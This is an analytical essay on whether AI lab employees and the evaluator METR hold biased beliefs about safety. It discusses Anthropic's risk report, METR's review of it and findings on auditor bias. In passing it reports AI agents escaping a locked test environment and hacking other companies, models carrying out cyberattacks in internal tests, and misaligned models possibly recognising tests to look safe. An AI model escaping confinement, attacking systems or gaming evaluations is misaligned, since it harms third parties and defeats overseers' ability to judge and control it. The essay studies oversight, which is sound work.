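Amodei went further than his company's statement. On 12 September he called for a slowdown and said that spending an extra year or two on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and said the industry had lied about the risks for too long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

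paddo argues that the two men agreed about the danger and not about what to do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and had objected to a private company deciding when to take the most dangerous steps. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He could endorse most of what Coxon said without giving up Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier, which was the part Coxon had rejected by leaving. In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon addressed protesters outside its headquarters.

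### Donations, lobbying and three dismissals

Some of the clearest disagreement at OpenAI was about politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wanted Alex Bores to lose his June congressional primary in New York. Bores defended the right of states to regulate AI safety. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, staff and executives gave to the same side.

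The OpenAI donations are fairly good evidence that these employees formed their own views, because they spent their own money opposing one of their most senior managers. Anthropic's unanimity is much harder to interpret, because employees could have held the same views before joining, come to believe the company's views while working there, or conformed to those around them.

A donation to a supporter of regulation is also indirect evidence about safeguards. A donor who wants AI companies regulated evidently doesn't trust all of them to regulate themselves, but she may still trust her own employer. The people who gave most are unlikely to be typical of a company with about 10,000 staff.

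*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a Californian bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation.

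OpenAI's explanation was that it has "a lot of debate" internally but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. A week before the July letter, it had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Public hostility to AI was also growing, and some of Curi's sources said executives had come to regard regulation as inevitable and wanted to make it as favourable as possible. Staff pressure, the new evidence and political calculation all pushed in the same direction within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

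People outside OpenAI seem to think its researchers have power. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

There is less sign that dissent has changed what OpenAI builds. After the hacking incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. But according to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This did not go against the letter, whose signatories had asked only for the means to slow down, so OpenAI could endorse them without changing much.

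On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needed to keep its systems safe. The reason it gave did not concern their opinions, though Curi presented the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent. The dismissals would be evidence that OpenAI punished dissent if the three had been prominent critics and the company had forgiven similar lapses by others. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may have become more careful about what they say, which would make the colleagues' silence since October harder to interpret.

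### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Little comparable evidence exists for the other American developers, and most of it comes from the July letter. Its signatories include Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, and Meta AI's chief scientist. Sixty-two people from Meta signed on the first day, but Trask did not estimate what share of the company's workforce they were.

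Some of the Google and Meta signatories were at least as blunt as those at Anthropic, and two of them doubted the sort of safeguard they work on. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Michael Tontchev, who leads work on Meta's safety-testing platform, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and thought the technical controls were "not on track to be ready".

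Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but he mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta. If those companies stayed silent, their employees had less protection, so each of their signatures is slightly stronger evidence of what the signer thinks. But Google's staff had some protection, since Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Axios notes that researchers have resigned from Google over safety, though after years of work and presumably with their shares already vested.

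xAI's staff are almost invisible. Mowshowitz found the company conspicuously missing from the letter, whereas Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* lists it among the signatories' employers, so a few people there may have signed. Their absence could mean that they trust xAI's safeguards, that they are afraid to speak, or that nobody asked them.

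### What speaking out costs

The researchers who speak most freely are among the hardest to replace. Companies competing for them have offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi describes policies that let them say almost anything they like on X. Hubinger and Marks contradicted Anthropic's reassuring tone and are not reported to have suffered for it. Their statements are still good evidence that they doubt the company is ready for superintelligence, but they don't show that either researcher would give up anything because of that doubt.

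Some signers of the letter, such as recruiters and salespeople at Anthropic, were employees a company could replace fairly easily. The 267 anonymous signatures on the first day suggest that some employees feared repercussions, even though their leaders had signed.

The number of signatures is also weak evidence of what the majority who did not sign believe. In a company of 1,000, 100 signatures could come from 100 people who doubt its safeguards and all sign, from a quarter of 400 doubters, or, if nobody doubts the safeguards, from 100 people who signed because the chief executive had. Researchers would need an anonymous survey of all staff to tell these cases apart.

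### Using the company's warning against its safeguards

Many of the critics based their arguments on their employers' own statements. In his comment on the letter, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI cited the company's view that humans should stay in control of AI development and that its pace should be decided democratically. He strongly agreed, but said such decisions are impossible while the public lacks information about what developers are training and how they use it internally. Hubinger also started from the claim that AI could kill everyone, arguing that a company therefore needs a very good plan for controlling it and that Anthropic does not have one.

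This reasoning fits partial internalisation. An employee who has heard and repeated for years that AI could cause extinction may have become surer of it than the evidence warrants, and then judged the safeguards with that risk in mind. The messaging would then have made her more critical of her employer. But an employee who had reached the same view independently, before joining or after reading about the hacked companies, would write the same comment.

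Some of the evidence suggests that staff formed their views independently of their employers' messaging. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, cited by Nolan, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of it. Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than a direct comparison suggests, because it covers only the next decade and the survey set no deadline. Even so, the survey shows that serious worry is not confined to Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, who also signed the letter, published an essay in March on restraining AI development, before Anthropic called in June for a way to pause. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, explained his signature by calling OpenAI's hacking incident a "clear and undeniable warning sign", which is what we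 would expect if he was responding to evidence.

Staff can also dissent about the danger without disputing the comparative claim. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. He and Hubinger stayed, while Coxon, who no longer accepted that reason, left. People may stay for their pay or their colleagues, but if those who reject the comparative claim tend to leave, the remaining staff will agree on it more than before, even if they discuss extinction openly.

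The critics were mainly talking about superintelligence, which neither company has claimed to be ready for. Most did not say that the safeguards on current products were inadequate. Hubinger's view that today's public models pose little danger is close to what Anthropic implies each time it releases one. He could be right, or he could have absorbed the company's confidence in its current safeguards while remaining frank about its future ones. To tell which, someone outside the company would have to use the same evidence to make a separate estimate of the danger from its current models.

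## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

The nonprofit evaluation group METR came close to making such a separate estimate in October 2026. Anthropic let it read the internal version of a risk report, in which the company estimated the danger its models pose and defended that estimate. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) was low. METR agreed, but not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training.

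### From a tripwire to an estimate

Under the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would stop if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out a different kind of document in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the policy might later impose. They argued that the models then in use carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

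In February 2026, version 3 of the policy required regular risk reports and removed much of the tripwire. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

Bias could affect the old policy too, because someone had to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the new policy relies more on estimates and less on promises, so a biased estimate can do more harm. Between the February and August reports, Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold may be an honest correction, or it may be a way of accepting a known fault, as at NASA. It is easier to tell which if the company sets the new threshold before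 it tests the model that might cross the old one.

### How Anthropic argued for "low"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a more capable, unreleased one called Model 2. In February the company had rated the risk from misaligned models "very low". It raised this to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low".

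The argument consists of eight claims. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be very good at doing harm unnoticed, and it expected little harm from the misalignment it already knew about. It considered it very unlikely that a model was severely misaligned in nearly all situations without anyone having noticed, and it expected little harm from hidden misalignment that appeared only in particular situations. It thought safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model attempted something catastrophic, though it was less sure of this for a model misaligned in nearly all situations. Anthropic also claimed that it had considered the right dangers and that there was little risk that anyone had made a model misaligned on purpose.

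The claim about hidden, pervasive misalignment needs the most support. Anthropic called such misalignment "very unlikely" overall, but only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each of four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned before the evidence is considered, and that a misaligned model looks fine on each of four lines of evidence half the time, while an aligned model always does. If the four are independent, a misaligned model looks fine on all of them one time in 16, so a model that looks fine on all four has a 1.5 percent chance of being misaligned. But if one trait, such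 as recognising tests, makes a misaligned model look fine on all four half the time, that chance is 11 percent.

Anthropic listed among the argument's limitations that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Listing weaknesses made people playing litigants in the laboratory less biased, but they did so before making their predictions. It is not known whether Anthropic's drafters wrote their list before or after settling on "low".

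### The same answer for a different reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. This last criticism is the most serious, because methods that would miss a higher risk can't provide evidence that the risk is low.

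Anthropic had also cited limited capabilities in the first of its eight claims, so the dispute was mainly about how much the rest of the argument added. In the table, two imaginary analysts agree about today's model for different reasons. Each multiplies the three chances to get the overall risk.

| Analyst and model | Model is misaligned | Misaligned model is capable of catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
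|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts training and safeguards, today's model | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Relies on limited capabilities, today's model | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Trusts training and safeguards, a far more capable model | 2% | 100% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Relies on limited capabilities, a far more capable model | 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

Both analysts put the risk from today's model at 0.1 percent, but their estimates for its successor differ by a factor of 50. An Anthropic employee who took METR's agreement as approval of the safeguards would therefore be too confident about the next model.

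After reading examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic uses automated systems to check what its models do inside the company, and some of these systems act only after the event. It has good reason to keep their failures confidential, since details could help someone evade the systems. But if a company publishes only the successes of its monitoring, even for good reasons, outsiders will overestimate how well it works.

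Anthropic published some embarrassing failures. Filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone at the company who assumed the filters were running everywhere would have sincerely overestimated their coverage, without having to talk themselves into it.

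Anthropic mostly responded to the review by allowing criticism and widening access. It could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led METR to make only minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Five days before the review came out, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Anthropic explained there that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Better access might give METR the information it lacks, but it would not by itself fix a method that cannot detect a higher risk.

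### Motivated reasoning, haste or disagreement

METR had previously accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the argument for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its reasons for agreeing included its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field.

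A company that wants to keep building AI needs its risk estimates to be low, so motivated reasoning is an obvious possible explanation for a low estimate. People who reason this way often keep their conclusion when an argument for it fails, and look for another argument. But Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" in August and published damaging facts, which one would not expect if it only wanted to reassure people. Raising the rating required little of Anthropic, though, because a "low" rating did not oblige it to stop using its models.

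Haste could produce the same weak arguments. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, its models change between reports, and the August report ran to 186 pages. Hurried authors should overstate some risks and understate others, and correct these mistakes when someone points them out. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report after METR's review, which is consistent with haste. However, a motivated author would also correct mistakes an outsider caught.

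Or the two organisations may simply weigh difficult evidence differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the private evidence can be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides are very uncertain. In the August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress, the point at which it expected self-improving AI might become a problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

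A record of dated predictions would help separate these explanations. Before each report, the drafters, METR and some Anthropic staff with no part in the messaging could privately estimate the chance of specific events over the next six months. Catastrophes are too rare to score predictions against, so the events might instead include monitoring missing a violation that testers planted, a model escaping from a test, or the next model crossing a threshold.

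If the drafters gave each of 20 possible failures a 5 percent chance, they would expect one failure in total. If those estimates were correct and the failures independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 400, so five failures would mean the drafters were either very unlucky or too optimistic. If they are mostly too optimistic, especially on questions that could delay a release, the likely cause is motivated reasoning. If they err in both directions and make smaller errors when they have more time, the likely cause is haste. If METR and the drafters are right about equally often, they probably just disagree.

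To detect self-persuasion, researchers would also need predictions from the same drafters before anyone assigned them to the report.

### Auditors who believe their clients

Accounting scandals made psychologists ask the same question about auditors, who are supposed to check a company's accounts but depend on the company for work. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which students read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The auditors then estimated how impartial experts would value the company, and earned a reward for accuracy. On average, the seller's auditors gave estimates 30 percent higher than the buyer's auditors did.

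Professional training did not seem to prevent the bias. The same article describes 139 professional auditors who judged five ambiguous accounting cases. They were on average 30 percent more likely to accept the accounts if they imagined that the company under audit had hired them, even though they had no real client or fee to lose.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman compared what people in such roles said publicly with what they judged privately when they had a reason to be accurate. The private judgements were biased too, so these participants seem to have believed their valuations, and threatening to punish them for lying would have done little good.

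A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat revealed a different problem. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for about half of 473 factories, as they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for being accurate.

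Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories responded by polluting less. Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not say how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

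The Gujarat auditors probably misreported knowingly, because honest errors would not bunch just below a legal limit, and auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. Bazerman's participants had biased beliefs. Changing who pays auditors and checking their results can correct deliberate misreporting fairly quickly, but an auditor who has come to see things as her client does will sincerely report her mistaken view, whoever pays her.

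### How independent METR is

METR has less financial reason to please Anthropic than the Gujarat auditors had to please the companies they audited. METR (2026) says it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But evaluators still depend on the company for access, and fear of losing that access can give them a reason to please it, as a fee would. Anthropic's control over what METR could publish has also varied.

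| What METR published in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | Information from the company, a staff interview and ten working days of testing | Could review and edit the summary |
| October, misalignment review | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| November, automated research | Extensive private data | Could redact private information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

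METR could state its main conclusions freely in November. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race. But readers had to trust METR's judgement because they could not examine most of the best evidence for it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, had warned about this problem some six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can judge the evaluators too and companies cannot get away with hiring friendly ones. She also thought companies' safety claims were too vague to verify or disprove. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims.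 Both could be right if evaluators first help produce claims precise enough to test.

Bias in METR's beliefs is a greater concern than dishonesty. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR on these grounds, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

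These ties could also make METR harsher, if its staff mix mainly with people who fear AI. Its published criticisms suggest that it doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophe in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and again in May, October and November 2026. That may be because the risk was low each time. Nobody has yet seen what METR would do, or what Anthropic would let it publish, if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

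### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto their risk analyses. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November fell short of that pledge, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

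Comparing a voluntary arrangement to bank supervision is too generous, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. In November, Amodei proposed something closer to bank supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The law would also let the government block risky training.

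Such a law could copy what worked in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a central fund, and a regulator could assign qualified evaluators by lottery and have a second team repeat part of their work. This would be harder than checking factory smoke, because few people can do the work and no instrument measures the risk of catastrophe. A second team could still check smaller things, such as whether monitoring catches a planted violation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate their concerns.

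These measures would address biased reporting better than biased belief. Evaluators who spend a year at Anthropic may come to share its confidence, even if someone else pays them and they can publish whatever they like. They will also learn things that outsiders don't know, so growing confidence would not prove they had lost their independence. METR could give the same private evidence to its six embedded staff and to colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic, and ask both groups for estimates. If the embedded staff were consistently more confident in the safeguards, that would be a reason to rotate them.
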